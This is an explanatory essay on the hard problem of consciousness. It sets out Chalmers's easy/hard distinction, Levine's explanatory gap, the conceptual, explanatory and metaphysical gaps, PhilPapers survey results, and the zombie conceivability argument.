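# The hard problem of consciousness and the reply that there is no metaphysical gap

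## What the hard problem asks

The hard problem of consciousness is to explain how the firing of nerve cells in a brain, or any other physical process, comes with experience, and why it does. A person looking at a ripe tomato can pick it out from the leaves, recognise it and say what colour it is. The person also sees red, and seeing red feels like something. Neuroscientists know roughly how to go about explaining these abilities, but it is much less clear what would count as an explanation of the feeling. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the problem its name in a talk in Tucson, Arizona, in 1994 and in a paper the following year, and philosophers of mind have argued about it ever since.

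Many philosophers and scientists reply that there is no hard problem because nothing in nature separates experience from the brain. This no-gap reply combines two claims. The first is that experience is itself physical, so that neither it nor the workings of the brain could occur without the other. The second is that anyone who accepts this has no hard problem left to solve. A fair number of philosophers seem to accept the first claim but reject the second. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 62 per cent accepted that there is a hard problem and about 30 per cent denied it, while about 52 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism. Unless rather different people answered the two questions, at least about one respondent in seven must hold both views.

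### Experience, function and the physical

Experience, in this debate, is the subjective side of a mental state. The usual definition comes from Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), which says that an organism is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. Nagel meant how things are for the organism itself, not what its life resembles. He chose bats because hardly anyone doubts that they have experience, while their main sense, echolocation, is unlike any human sense. A zoologist can try to imagine hanging upside down in an attic all day and catching insects by mouth at dusk, but this gives at best some idea of what it would be like for a zoologist to behave as a bat does, not of what it is like for the bat. Philosophers also call experience in Nagel's sense phenomenal consciousness.

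A state's function is its causal role, meaning what causes the state and what behaviour and further states it causes. For example, a shortage of water in the body causes thirst, and thirst causes the animal to look for water. The word "function" here does not imply that anyone, or natural selection, designed the state for that role.

Physicalism is the view that everything, including experience, is either physical or necessarily fixed by the physical, much as the dots on a newspaper page fix the photograph, so that copying every dot copies the picture. Dualism is the view that experience exists in addition to the physical, though a dualist need not believe in souls. In Chalmers's version, experience is a basic feature of the world, like mass and electric charge, and basic laws of nature link it to physical processes.

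Many physicalists model their view on the discovery that water is H2O. Chemists had to investigate to learn this, because nobody could have worked it out by thinking about the word "water". Philosophers call such an identity a posteriori, which means that people can know it only by investigation. But water and H2O are still the same thing, so there could not be a bucket full of liquid H2O with no water in it. Pain might likewise be a certain kind of brain activity, even though no one could work this out from the concept of pain.

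### The easy problems and the further question

Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, starts from the variety of things that people mean by "consciousness". Seven of them, he thinks, pose no difficulty of principle:

- telling stimuli apart, sorting them and reacting to them;
- bringing information together within one cognitive system;
- reporting one's own mental states;
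- having access to one's own internal states;
- focusing attention;
- controlling behaviour deliberately;
- being awake and not asleep.

Chalmers calls the problems of explaining these the easy problems, with some irony, since he expects the details to take a century or two of difficult work. They are easy in the sense that researchers know what an answer would look like. Each item on the list is something a system does, and explaining it means specifying a mechanism that does it. The mechanism may be described in neural terms (these cells, with these connections) or computational terms (these operations on this information). For example, scientists explain the ability to report one's mental states by finding the mechanism that retrieves information about those states and makes it available for speech. Plenty of detail will remain to fill in, but anyone who claimed to have explained how people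 make the reports, and not how the states are reportable, would be misunderstanding the word "reportable".

Biologists explained the gene in the same way. Chalmers's contrast between the easy problems and the hard one depends on the steps in that explanation.

1. A gene is whatever stores hereditary information and transmits it from one generation to the next.
2. DNA stores and transmits that information, by a mechanism that biologists can describe.
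3. So whoever has explained how DNA does this has explained the gene.

Step 1 states what "gene" means, and step 2 is a discovery. Someone who accepts the discovery but complains that biologists have not explained how DNA comes to be a gene has lost track of what the word means, because being a gene is nothing more than doing that job.

Suppose a neuroscientist explains how the brain discriminates, integrates and reports information from the eyes, and someone objects that this does not explain how anybody experiences the information. Chalmers holds that this objector has not misunderstood a word, because having an experience does not mean discriminating, integrating and reporting. Experience therefore lacks the kind of functional definition that let the mechanism explain the gene, and an account of the brain's mechanism leaves experience unexplained. One can still sensibly ask why all the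 processing does not go on "in the dark", with no feeling at all. Chalmers calls this shortfall the explanatory gap, a phrase he takes from Joseph Levine.

Much therefore depends on whether "experience" can be defined in terms of function. Nagel had already argued that it cannot, because one could ascribe any system of functional states to robots that behaved like people but experienced nothing. He added in a note that such robots may be impossible, because anything complex enough to behave like a person might have to have experiences. But if so, nobody could learn this by analysing the concept of experience.

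Some philosophers think the missing step is there. Daniel Dennett, the best known of them, held that when he examined his own mind he found nothing that needed explaining beyond reactions and abilities. Chalmers (1997) admits in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, his reply to critics, that his arguments assume a concept of consciousness distinct from any concept of function, and that Dennett disputes this. Chalmers answers that in informal polls most people think something beyond the functions needs explaining, and that Dennett himself calls his own position counterintuitive. That seems enough to put the burden of argument on Dennett, though a poll is weak evidence about whether there is anything more to explain. The comparison with the gene shows where the two sides disagree, but it cannot persuade a reader who already thinks that "pain" is a word for a causal role.

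### A stubbed toe

The division is easier to see in a particular case. Someone walks into a table leg. Suppose that neuroscience is complete and no mechanism remains unknown. Scientists could then explain:

- how the blow sets off impulses in the nerve endings of the toe, and how these travel up the leg to the spinal cord and the brain;
- why the leg jerks back before the person has decided anything;
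- how the brain places the damage in the left big toe and not the right one;
- why the person loses the thread of the conversation, hops, swears and says "I've stubbed my toe";
- how the person learns to steer round that table, and why the toe gets careful treatment for a week;
- how a painkiller takes the edge off all this;
- which patterns of brain activity occur when people say that something hurts and are absent when they say that it does not.

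They could even explain some facts about the pain itself. A stubbed toe tends to hurt twice, first with a sharp stab and a moment later with a dull ache. The impulses behind the stab travel along fast nerve fibres, while those behind the ache travel along thinner fibres at only about a metre a second. The toe is a long way from the head, so the ache comes later.

If Chalmers is right, the scientists would leave out why any of this hurts. One can trace the causes from the table leg to the swear word without ever having to mention a feeling to explain the next event. The scientists would also leave out why the ache feels as it does, and not like an itch or the smell of mothballs. Even the explanation of why the ache comes late assumes that it begins when the slow impulses reach the brain, and that assumption is part of the link between nerve impulses and feeling that nobody has explained.

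Finding a correlation between brain activity and reports of pain is different from explaining it, whichever side one takes on the hard problem. The two are easy to confuse because the correlation can look like an explanation of pain. In Goff and Sobrado's dialogue *On the Mind-Body Problem* (2026), the philosopher Philip Goff says researchers have had some success in working out which brain activity goes with which experience, although they agree on no general theory even of that. He thinks they have had no success at all in explaining why the activity goes with a feeling. Many physicalists would call that too harsh, or would say that nobody should try to give the explanation he asks for.

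### The question returns

Chalmers checked his diagnosis against the scientific theories of the time, including the global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in a 1988 book. On this theory, the mind contains many specialised unconscious processors that exchange information through a central workspace. Whatever one processor sends there becomes available to all the others, and the contents of the workspace are the contents of consciousness.

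Baars used the model to account for many differences between conscious and unconscious thinking, and Chalmers does not dispute that. He is even willing to suppose that the contents of a person's experience are exactly the contents of the workspace. But this leaves open why the person experiences that information. The theory supports only one answer, that the information is globally accessible, and Baars's model contains nothing more to explain why global accessibility should bring experience with it.

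Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that consciousness rests on oscillations in the cerebral cortex at between 35 and 75 cycles a second. The oscillations might explain how the brain binds information about one object, such as its colour and shape, and perhaps how it holds that information in working memory. Crick and Koch did not address why binding and storage should come with experience. Koch acknowledged this in an interview, suggesting that one should "first forget about the really difficult aspects", such as subjective feelings, and study something more tractable.

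Chalmers argues that we can ask of any proposed process why it should come with experience, whether it is an oscillation, a broadcast, a chaotic system or a quantum event in brain cells. The question remains because explaining how a process unfolds only adds detail about how it unfolds.

People can ask "why?" after any explanation, so the fact that they can ask it about consciousness may not show that consciousness is a special case. Tony Sobrado raises a similar worry in his dialogue with Goff, that even if scientists found a marker in the brain for subjective experience, one could still ask why it marks experience, and so on without end. Goff's example of ice gives some reason to think that consciousness is different. Once people understand that the H2O molecules in ice lock together in an ordered lattice, they stop asking why ice is rigid, but people who understand Baars's workspace still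 ask why it comes with experience.

When asked why globally accessible information is experienced, Baars can reply that experiencing something simply is having the information globally accessible, just as being water simply is being H2O. On this view, there are not two things to connect. The main dispute over the no-gap reply is whether it answers the question or only forbids it.

### An old difficulty with a new name

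Two years after his paper came out, Chalmers wrote that it had contributed only "a catchy name" and a small reworking of points that philosophers already knew. He said the name caught on because everyone had known all along what the hard problem was.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz described a version of the hard problem in the *Monadology* of 1714. He imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, large enough for a visitor to walk into, like a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing against one another, but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz treated thinking and feeling together. A visitor who knew about computers might well be able to work out from the moving parts how the mill does sums or plans a route. Chalmers in effect leaves thinking to cognitive science and limits the hard problem to feeling.

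Nagel traced the difficulty to points of view. He argued that a Martian scientist without eyes could understand lightning, because lightning has a nature apart from how it looks, and we grasp that nature better the further we move from the human viewpoint. But what it is like to see lightning is tied to a particular type of viewpoint, so a description that abandons that viewpoint seems to lose what it was meant to describe. Nagel does not mention functions here, so a reader who doubts Chalmers's analysis of the easy problems may still find the argument persuasive.

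### Four questions in one

People who ask "Why is there experience at all?" may be asking any of four questions, which rest on different assumptions.

Chalmers's central question is why certain physical processes come with experience when, as far as anyone can tell from a description of them, they could have occurred without it. In a later paper, *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?*, he defines the hard problem as the problem of explaining how and why physical processes "give rise to" consciousness. Anyone who asks this assumes that experience in Nagel's sense exists. Illusionists reject the question because they think that experience with special felt properties only seems to exist.

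Anyone who asks how the brain "gives rise to" experience may also be assuming that they are two things, since a thing does not ordinarily give rise to itself. A physicalist who identifies them denies that they are two things. Sobrado attributes this complaint about the phrase to the psychologist Susan Blackmore. Goff has stopped using the term "hard problem" for nearly the opposite reason. He says many people take it to imply that physical reality comes first and that consciousness somehow has to come out of it, which is unfair to those who think consciousness is fundamental.

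Both are fair complaints about the wording. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* has a more careful version, in which the problem is to explain why any physical state is conscious rather than nonconscious. A physicalist who believes that pains are brain states can accept this question as it stands. Many brain states, including those that regulate the heartbeat, are not experiences, and it is reasonable to ask what distinguishes them from those that are.

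Another question is why an experience has the quality it has. Majeed (2015), in *The Hard Problem & Its Explanatory Targets*, distinguishes two explanatory targets of the hard problem: the fact that physical processing produces experiences with some felt character, and the fact that those experiences have the particular felt qualities they do. Anyone judging a proposed solution needs to know which target it is meant to explain, because a theory can do well on one without addressing the other.

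In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, the philosophers Susan Hurley and Alva Noë distinguish an absolute gap from two comparative gaps. The absolute gap concerns why neural activity comes with any experience at all. The comparative gaps concern the quality of experience: why activity in some part of the cortex goes with an experience of red rather than green, or with seeing rather than hearing. The comparative gaps, at least, can be studied by experiment. In people who have been blind from an early age, areas of cortex that normally serve vision can take part in reading Braille, yet the readers experience touch. So the location of the activity does not determine what the experience is like. Hurley and Noë look for the answer in how brain, body and surroundings interact as a person moves and perceives. They offer this as an answer to the comparative questions and do not try to answer the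 absolute one.

Chalmers allows for similar partial progress. An account of how the visual system tells colours apart might explain why orange seems to lie between red and yellow, or why the visual field has the geometry it has. Such an explanation assumes that seeing colours feels like something. Anyone who thinks that more remains to be explained about orange must also assume that its felt quality is more than its position among the other colours, since otherwise explaining the position would explain the quality.

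Another question is which things have experience. *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 2018) uses the ordinary view that people are conscious while trees and rocks are not to fix the meaning of "conscious". Cases between people and trees are harder. Nagel says he wrote about bats rather than wasps or flounders because people gradually lose confidence that there is any experience as they go further down the evolutionary tree. Asking which creatures are conscious assumes that there is a fact of the matter in each case and that something observable, such as behaviour or anatomy, is evidence of it. The question could be answered without explaining why anything is conscious. A biologist with a perfectly reliable consciousness meter could identify every conscious animal in a zoo and still not know why any of them is conscious.

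The remaining question is what experience is for and why it evolved. People outside philosophy often ask this first, and it seems to have a straightforward answer. Pain makes animals pull away from what is injuring them, and animals that did not pull away left fewer descendants.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad examines this answer in *Why a disposition to feel and then to do*. On this account, injury causes pain, and pain makes us withdraw the hand. But Harnad observes that survival required only the withdrawal, "an act, not a sentiment". A creature wired to go straight from injury to withdrawal would have done equally well, so the pain looks like an extra step, and he takes the hard problem to be explaining why that step evolved. The body does protect itself in many ways that nobody feels, such as narrowing the pupils in bright light and clotting blood. Sobrado similarly points out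 that plants get by without conscious experience, and concludes that an evolutionary account takes one "only halfway". Plants are weak evidence, though, since they do not do most of what animals do. Flexible learning, or weighing one danger against another, may require experience. Chalmers allows for this, saying expressly that experience may turn out to have an important role in thinking.

Suppose that experience has an evolutionary role, and that biologists discover exactly what it is. They would then know why natural selection favoured creatures with experience over creatures without it, but they would have assumed that some arrangements of nerve cells come with experience in the first place. Similarly, natural selection explains why vertebrates have haemoglobin, which carries oxygen round the body. Chemists have to explain why a molecule of that shape takes up oxygen and releases it,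 and they would face that question even if no animal had ever evolved. An evolutionary account of pain explains why animals have it, but the hard problem remains because we lack an explanation of why certain arrangements of nerve cells come with pain at all.

A physicalist can fairly object that Harnad wrongly counts the feeling of pain as a separate step between the injury and the withdrawal. If the pain is the brain process that leads from one to the other, then selection for the process was selection for the pain. That would settle what pain is for, but one could still ask why this process is a pain when the one that narrows the pupils does not feel like anything.

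## Conceptual, explanatory and metaphysical gaps

A physicalist may hold that the pain of a stubbed toe is a brain process, not something separate from it, and still admit that nobody could work out from a description of the process that it hurts, or that nobody understands why it does. Philosophers use the word "gap" both for a separation between the pain and the process and for these limits on our understanding, so two people can argue about "the gap" while one is talking about the world and the other about our understanding of it.

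Suppose P is the whole physical truth about the world, down to the last particle, and Q is some truth about experience, for instance that somebody's toe aches. Then there is

- a conceptual gap if no one, however good at reasoning, could get from P to Q by reasoning alone;
- an explanatory gap if P does not make it intelligible why Q is true;
- a metaphysical gap if P could have been true and Q false.

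The letters come from Chalmers, whose *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (2002) treats conceptual and explanatory gaps together as "epistemic" and calls the metaphysical gap "ontological". The conceptual and explanatory gaps are worth keeping apart, because a fact can follow from other facts that do not explain it. For example, we can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall.

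A gap in knowledge can also exist without a gap in reality. In 1750 nobody knew that water was made of hydrogen and oxygen, and a sensible person could believe it was an element, but it was still H2O. This gap was smaller than a conceptual gap as just defined, because people in 1750 were missing information. Chalmers argues that someone who had all of P could work out that H2O is the stuff that falls as rain, fills lakes and freezes in winter, and therefore that it is water.

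A real difference between two things does not prevent one from explaining the other. Fire is not smoke, and some fires produce no smoke, but a chemist who knows what is burning and how much air reaches it can explain the smoke. So even a dualist may hope for some explanation of experience, though it will need laws that physics does not contain.

A metaphysical gap implies a conceptual gap. If every physical truth could have held without a particular ache, that ache cannot be deduced from those truths alone. The dispute is over whether a gap in what we can deduce or explain also implies a metaphysical gap.

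### Levine on heat and pain

The phrase "explanatory gap" goes back to Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, where he reworks an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Both compare two statements:

- Heat is the motion of molecules.
- Pain is the firing of C-fibres.

C-fibres are the thin, slow nerve fibres that carry the ache that follows the first sharp pain of a stubbed toe. Philosophers writing on this problem use "the firing of C-fibres" as a placeholder for whatever physical process pain turns out to be.

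Kripke held that the identities of heat with molecular motion and of pain with C-fibre firing, if true at all, could not have been false. Yet both seem as if they could have been false. He explained this away for heat by saying that people who think they are imagining heat without moving molecules are really imagining something else that makes us feel warm. The same explanation fails for pain, because whatever feels like pain is pain. Kripke took this as a reason to reject the second identity.

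Levine thinks a physicalist can dismiss the impression that pain could occur without C-fiber firing, since how things seem is a poor guide to what is possible. But he wants to know why a similar impression goes away for heat and persists for pain. He answers that identifying heat with the motion of molecules explains everything about heat that needed explaining, while identifying pain with C-fiber firing leaves something unexplained.

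1. Before anyone knew what heat was, people picked it out by what it does. It makes us feel warm, drives up the mercury in a thermometer and makes some gases rise.
2. Physics and chemistry make it intelligible how moving molecules do these things.
3. The concept of heat contained nothing beyond this causal role, so there is nothing left to explain.
4. The concept of pain also includes a causal role, and C-fibres account for it in the same way. A sharp object excites nerve endings, these excite the C-fibres, and the C-fibres set off the attempt to get away.
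5. But the concept of pain also includes how pain feels, and nothing about C-fibre firing suits that feeling better than it would suit some other.
6. So even if pain is C-fibre firing, the identity leaves the way pain feels unexplained.

Levine agrees that the molecular account of heat, too, leaves out an experience, the feeling of warmth, but he points out that this is the problem of experience again and not a further problem about heat.

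Levine illustrates the fifth step with colour. Suppose R is the full physical account of what happens in someone who looks at a ripe McIntosh apple, and G is the account for a ripe cucumber. He finds it as easy to imagine that G underlies the experience we have when looking at apples as that R does. He thinks that if R explained how the apple looks, this swap should seem absurd to us.

Functionalists, who identify pain with a functional state rather than a particular kind of tissue, might hope to avoid the explanatory gap. On their view, C-fibre firing is only one way of being in pain. Levine replies that one can still ask why a state with that function should feel the way pain does.

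Perhaps the link between C-fibres and pain is a brute fact with no further explanation. Physicists do not derive the gravitational constant from anything more basic, and few people feel that this leaves falling bodies unexplained. Levine admits that he cannot answer this objection properly without a theory of what makes something intelligible, which he does not have. His partial answer is that minds occur only in large, highly organised physical systems. A physicalist expects whatever happens at that level to be intelligible from what happens lower down, so a brute fact there would be odd. This is a problem for physicalists in particular. Chalmers can accept basic laws about experience because he already counts it among the basic features of the world.

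### The creature without C-fibres

Levine draws a second conclusion, that if some identity between pain and a physical state is true, we cannot find out exactly which one. Suppose visitors arrive from another planet who wince, limp and complain just as we do. They have no C-fibres. Their nervous system is hydraulic, and when they hurt themselves, or seem to, D-valves open inside them. (Levine borrows the hydraulic creature from the philosopher David Lewis.)

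If pain is the firing of C-fibres, the visitors do not feel our pain. But pain might instead be the broader state of having either firing C-fibres or open D-valves, in which case the visitors do feel it. Experiments on humans cannot decide between the two hypotheses, because a human with firing C-fibres is in both states. The visitors' behaviour cannot decide between them either, because they would limp and complain whichever hypothesis was true.

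If we knew which properties of C-fibre firing made it feel as it does, we could find out whether opening D-valves feels the same by checking whether it has those properties too. We have such an explanation for heat, so we don't wonder whether a gas with fast-moving molecules in another galaxy is hot.

Sydney Shoemaker had proposed a rule that would exclude such either-or states. Under this rule, if C-fibre firing alone explains the effects of pain in human beings, then the state of having either firing C-fibres or open D-valves is not a candidate for being pain. Levine answers that the rule assumes the disputed claim that the causal role of pain settles how it feels.

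The argument from the visitors seems stronger than an appeal to the sense that C-fibres and pain don't fit together, which a hard-headed physicalist may not share. Anyone who identifies pain with a physical state has to say which state it is. A physicalist could reply that this question has no exact answer, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap, but it is hard to believe that there is no exact answer to whether a screaming visitor is in pain.

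Levine is not arguing for dualism. He writes that "one cannot conclude from my version of the argument that materialism is false", where materialism is the older name for physicalism. He concludes that an identity between pain and a physical state would leave something unexplained, and that we could not establish exactly which identity held. In a later passage that appears in Wikipedia's *Joseph Levine (philosopher)*, he called the materialist's reply to arguments like Kripke's "right in the end" but insisted that we still lack an explanation of the mental in physical terms. According to Closer To Truth's *Levine’s Explanatory Gap*, he increasingly questions in his more recent work whether physicalism can provide one.

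### Structure and dynamics

Levine's argument compares cases, whereas Chalmers's 1995 paper offers a general reason why no physical account could explain pain as the molecular account explains heat. Physics describes how things are arranged in space and time (their structure) and how that arrangement changes (their dynamics). From such descriptions we can derive only further facts about structure and dynamics. For example, we can derive the pressure on the wall of a bicycle tyre from the motions of the molecules inside it, and from the activity of enough nerve cells we might derive that a person will shout. But in Chalmers's view, the fact that the person feels something is not a fact about structure or dynamics, so it cannot be derived in this way.

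The later paper puts the argument as two premises and a conclusion.

1. A physical account explains only structure and function.
2. An explanation of structure and function is not enough to explain consciousness.
3. So no physical account explains consciousness.

Most parties accept the first premise, about what sort of thing physics provides. The second is more disputed because it depends on the contrast between experience and the gene, which Dennett and others reject. In 1995 Chalmers also supported the second premise by saying that we can coherently suppose any given physical process to occur without experience, which is the idea behind the zombie argument. So the point about structure and dynamics is better at explaining why there is a conceptual gap, if there is one, than at persuading anyone who doubts the gap exists.

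The argument from structure and dynamics, like Levine's, reaches a conclusion about explanation. To get from there to dualism, Chalmers needs a further premise, that whatever cannot be physically explained is not physical. A physicalist can accept the conclusion and reject this premise. The step is easy to miss in the 1995 paper because Chalmers writes that experience "is not entailed by the physical", which can mean either that nobody could deduce experience from the physical facts or that the physical facts could have held without experience. The argument supports the first claim but does not establish the second.

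### Chalmers's technical note

Chalmers anticipated this objection. In a technical note in his 1995 paper, he describes philosophers who accept a conceptual gap between physical processes and experience but deny a metaphysical one, so that experience might still in some sense be physical. He names Christopher Hill, Levine and Brian Loar, and says they usually appeal to Kripke's view that a posteriori identities such as "water is H2O" are necessary. If "pain is such-and-such a brain process" is another of these identities, we should not expect to establish it just by thinking about pain.

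The note replies that this either misunderstands Kripke's examples or requires a new kind of necessity that we have no reason to believe in. The later paper explains the reasoning. People who suppose that water is not H2O are imagining a possible world in which some other liquid fills the lakes, and misdescribing it. Once they have all the physical facts about the actual world, they can deduce that water is H2O. Physicalists of this kind have to say that someone with all the physical facts still could not deduce that there is pain, even though those facts make pain necessary. Chalmers thinks Kripke's examples offer no precedent for this.

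Chalmers also replies that even if experiences are identical to brain processes, physicalists who defend this identity still accept an explanatory gap. He argues that nobody can derive the principles connecting brain processes with experiences from the laws of physics, so a theory of consciousness has to take them as basic. The theory will then resemble a dualist's, with a list of basic connections that nothing further explains. In 2002 he adds that such a view keeps the letter of materialism but gives up much of its spirit.

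The two answers bear on different halves of the no-gap reply. If the appeal to Kripke fails, physicalists lose one defence of the claim that there is no metaphysical gap. If their theory has to contain unexplained connections, a problem remains even without a metaphysical gap, which threatens the second half of the reply. This second objection is more awkward for most physicalists because it does not depend on Chalmers being right about necessity. Its weak point is the word "connections". A law connects two things, so one can ask why they go together, but some physicalists, including David Papineau, hold that an identity raises no such question.

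### Who accepts which gap

Chalmers sorts the positions by letter, from type A to type F. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Chalmers on consciousness and its place in nature, contd* (2011) also lists plainer names, including a priori physicalism for type A and a posteriori physicalism for type B.

| Position | Conceptual gap | Explanatory gap | Metaphysical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A priori physicalism (A) | No | No | No |
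| A posteriori physicalism (B) | Yes | Usually yes, though some deny it | No |
| Mysterianism (C) | For human beings, yes; for an ideal reasoner, no | Yes, and human beings may never close it | No |
| Dualism (D and E) | Yes | Yes, unless new basic laws fill it | Yes |
| Russellian monism (F) | Yes, if "physical" covers only what physics describes | The same | Depends on what counts as physical |

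A priori physicalists think that explaining the functions explains everything. Some say that consciousness is a set of functions, and others say that it does not exist. Chalmers regards this as mostly a disagreement about the word "consciousness", since both groups agree that we can report, attend and control our behaviour, and that we are not conscious in any further sense. He thinks that they deny something obvious and so need exceptionally strong arguments. They would answer that why it seems obvious is one more thing for science to explain.

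A posteriori physicalism is the view that fits most naturally with the claim that there is no metaphysical gap but experience is still puzzling. Its supporters rely on the comparison with water and H2O, but they disagree about whether it also removes the need for an explanation.

Mysterians believe that an explanation exists but that we are too limited to grasp it. Colin McGinn, the best-known of them, holds that the human mind is closed to the solution, much as a dog's mind is closed to algebra. Chalmers groups mysterians with those who expect someone to close the gap one day, perhaps after a scientific revolution.

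Dualists disagree about whether experience affects the brain. Interactionists (type D) think it does. Epiphenomenalists (type E) think the brain produces experience but experience has no effect on the brain, so the pain of a stubbed toe does not cause a person to swear. Both accept a metaphysical gap, so both reject the no-gap reply.

Russellian monism, named after Bertrand Russell, starts from the claim that physics describes what mass and charge do but not what they are in themselves. Their inner nature may be experience, or something that makes up experience. A Russellian monist can accept the argument from structure and dynamics and attribute the gap to what physics leaves out. Someone who knew the inner nature of matter as well as its behaviour might be able to deduce experiences such as an ache. Whether there is a metaphysical gap then depends on whether the inner nature counts as physical,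 which seems to be a matter of choice.

Philosophers who agree about the explanatory gap may disagree about whether it would justify belief in dualism. The paper *Reductive explanation and the ‘explanatory gap’* counts Frank Jackson and Chalmers among those who think it would, and Levine, McGinn and Scott Sturgeon among those who deny it.

### How many philosophers accept a gap

The best figures on philosophers' views come from the 2020 PhilPapers survey, reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023). Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 completed it. A hard problem was accepted by 62.4 per cent of 998 respondents, and 51.9 per cent of 1,733 respondents accepted or leaned towards physicalism.

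Every respondent got the question about the mind, but the software assigned the question about the hard problem to a random sixth of them and let the others choose whether to answer it. These volunteers do not seem to have raised the share of yes answers, though they may well care more about consciousness than most philosophers do. In the randomly chosen group, 56.0 per cent said yes and 23.2 per cent said no, compared with 54.6 and 26.0 per cent of everyone who saw the question. The totals behind these percentages include people who skipped the question or did not know the issue.

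Suppose that the same 1,000 people answered both questions in these proportions. About 624 would accept the hard problem, and about 519 would be physicalists. Even if all 376 people who do not accept the hard problem were physicalists, the other 143 physicalists, more than a quarter of the total, would have to accept it. It is also possible that all 519 accept it.

The published correlations suggest that the true overlap between physicalism and belief in the hard problem is well above the minimum. A correlation runs from −1, for views that never go together, to 1, for views that always do. Bourget and Chalmers report a correlation of 0.37 between dualism and belief in the hard problem, among 711 respondents. Their list of the strongest correlations stops at about 0.35 and does not pair physicalism with the hard problem, so that correlation is presumably between −0.35 and 0.35. If the two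 views were uncorrelated, about 32 per cent of respondents would hold both. At a correlation of −0.35, about 24 per cent would. These estimates are rough, since the survey used a five-point scale and the calculation treats every answer as yes or no, but between a quarter and a third seems a reasonable guess.

Another question in the survey, about zombies, comes closer to distinguishing the conceptual gap from the metaphysical one. Zombies are imagined physical duplicates of conscious people that have no experience. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, the most popular answer, at 36.5 per cent, was that zombies are conceivable but not possible, which amounts to accepting the first gap and denying the second. Another 24.4 per cent thought zombies possible, and 16.4 per cent thought them inconceivable.

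At the end of a summer institute on consciousness, 28 people, including Chalmers, filled in a much smaller poll, *Philosophy by Democracy*. Asked whether there is a deep explanatory gap between physical processes and consciousness, 12 said yes without qualification, 10 said yes but that it was not a metaphysical gap, 4 said that it could in principle be closed, and 1 said no. People who attend a summer institute on consciousness are not a representative sample of philosophers.

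## The zombie argument for a metaphysical gap

Levine argued only for a gap in explanation. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers tries to move from that to a metaphysical gap by asking what is possible. If every physical fact could have held without anybody feeling anything, then experience is something more than the physical facts, however well we may one day understand the brain. We can't observe other ways the world might have been, so Chalmers relies on what we can coherently conceive.

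The usual example is the philosophical zombie. A person's zombie twin would match that person atom for atom. It would hop and swear after walking into a table leg, and a brain scan would show nothing unusual, but it would have no conscious experience. DeBrota and List (2026) point out in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* that the twin would survive just as well as the person, because it would respond to its surroundings in exactly the same way.

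P is again the whole physical truth about the world, and Q is a truth about experience, say that somebody is in pain. In its plainest form the argument runs:

1. P without Q is conceivable.
2. If P without Q is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If P without Q is possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

"Possible" here includes things that the actual laws of nature rule out. Chalmers does not think that zombies live among us or that anyone could build one, because he believes that laws of nature tie experience to certain physical processes. But those laws might have been different. Kripke imagines God creating the world and asks whether God had anything left to do after putting every particle in place. A physicalist has to answer no, so hardly anyone disputes the third premise, that physicalism is false if zombies are possible.

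Q must be chosen carefully, because a physicalist can allow that another universe could contain all our particles and also some ghosts. If Q were "nobody in this room is in pain", a ghost suffering in the room would make P true and Q false without contradicting physicalism about our universe. So Q has to be a positive truth, such as "somebody is in pain", or P has to include the clause that there is nothing more.

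The argument would still work if we could conceive only of a physical duplicate whose experience differed from the original's for a moment, in one shade at one point in the background of the visual field. Anyone who finds a double that walks and talks but feels nothing too strange to assess can consider this case instead.

The reasoning may sound like René Descartes's argument that the mind is distinct from the body because he could conceive of one without the other. The standard reply to Descartes is that someone ignorant of astronomy can imagine the morning star without the evening star, although both are the planet Venus. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers answers that his own argument does not depend on whether two things are identical. He imagines a case in which all the physical facts hold but some other fact does not, and concludes that the physical facts are not all the facts.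 He admits that a critic can still question whether a case is possible just because he can imagine it.

### Conceivable to a perfect reasoner

People can loosely conceive of impossible things. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no two cubes of positive whole numbers add up to another cube, and likewise for fourth and higher powers. Since 6³ + 8³ is 728, just one less than 9³, it is easy to suppose that some larger numbers give an exact sum. Mathematicians could not rule this out for more than three and a half centuries, until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s. Because truths of arithmetic could not have been otherwise, an exact sum had been impossible all along.

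Chalmers would say that the exact sum was prima facie conceivable, because people who thought about it could not rule it out, but never ideally conceivable. A statement is ideally conceivable only if no reasoning, however long or clever, could refute it without observation. Critics often cite Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. They say that we can conceive of its being true and of its being false, though only one is possible. Chalmers replies that there is no reason to think both would survive ideal reasoning. His claim that whatever is conceivable is possible refers to ideal conceivability.

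Chalmers also distinguishes failing to refute a statement from coherently imagining a situation that makes it true, which he calls positive conceivability. Nobody ever coherently imagined the exact sum working. One can picture a mathematician writing three enormous numbers on a blackboard to applause, but that is only picturing an announcement. Chalmers thinks zombies are different because we seem to conceive quite clearly of a world without experience, whereas with Fermat we were merely unable to settle the question by reasoning.

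People may not conceive of zombies very clearly. Nobody imagines a hundred billion nerve cells at work. Most people picture a person from the outside and add that this person feels nothing. That addition may be no better supported than the belief that a proof is valid because one can picture an audience applauding it at a blackboard. The claim that zombies are ideally conceivable, meaning that ideal reasoning would find no contradiction in them, therefore needs an argument as well as a picture. Chalmers argues that P, the complete physical description of the world, specifies only structure and dynamics. It could therefore rule out zombies only if our concept of experience were a concept of some function, and he thinks it is not.

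We sometimes know what an ideal reasoner would find, though one might also object that we can't because we are not ideal reasoners ourselves. For example, we know that no ideal reasoner could make sense of 0 = 1, and that none could establish just by thinking that there is a table in this room.

### Why water is a problem and pain is a different one

Without empirical evidence, even perfect reasoning would reveal no contradiction in "water is not H2O", yet water could not have been anything else. So it seems that a statement can be ideally conceivable and still impossible, and a posteriori physicalists say this is true of the statement that zombies exist.

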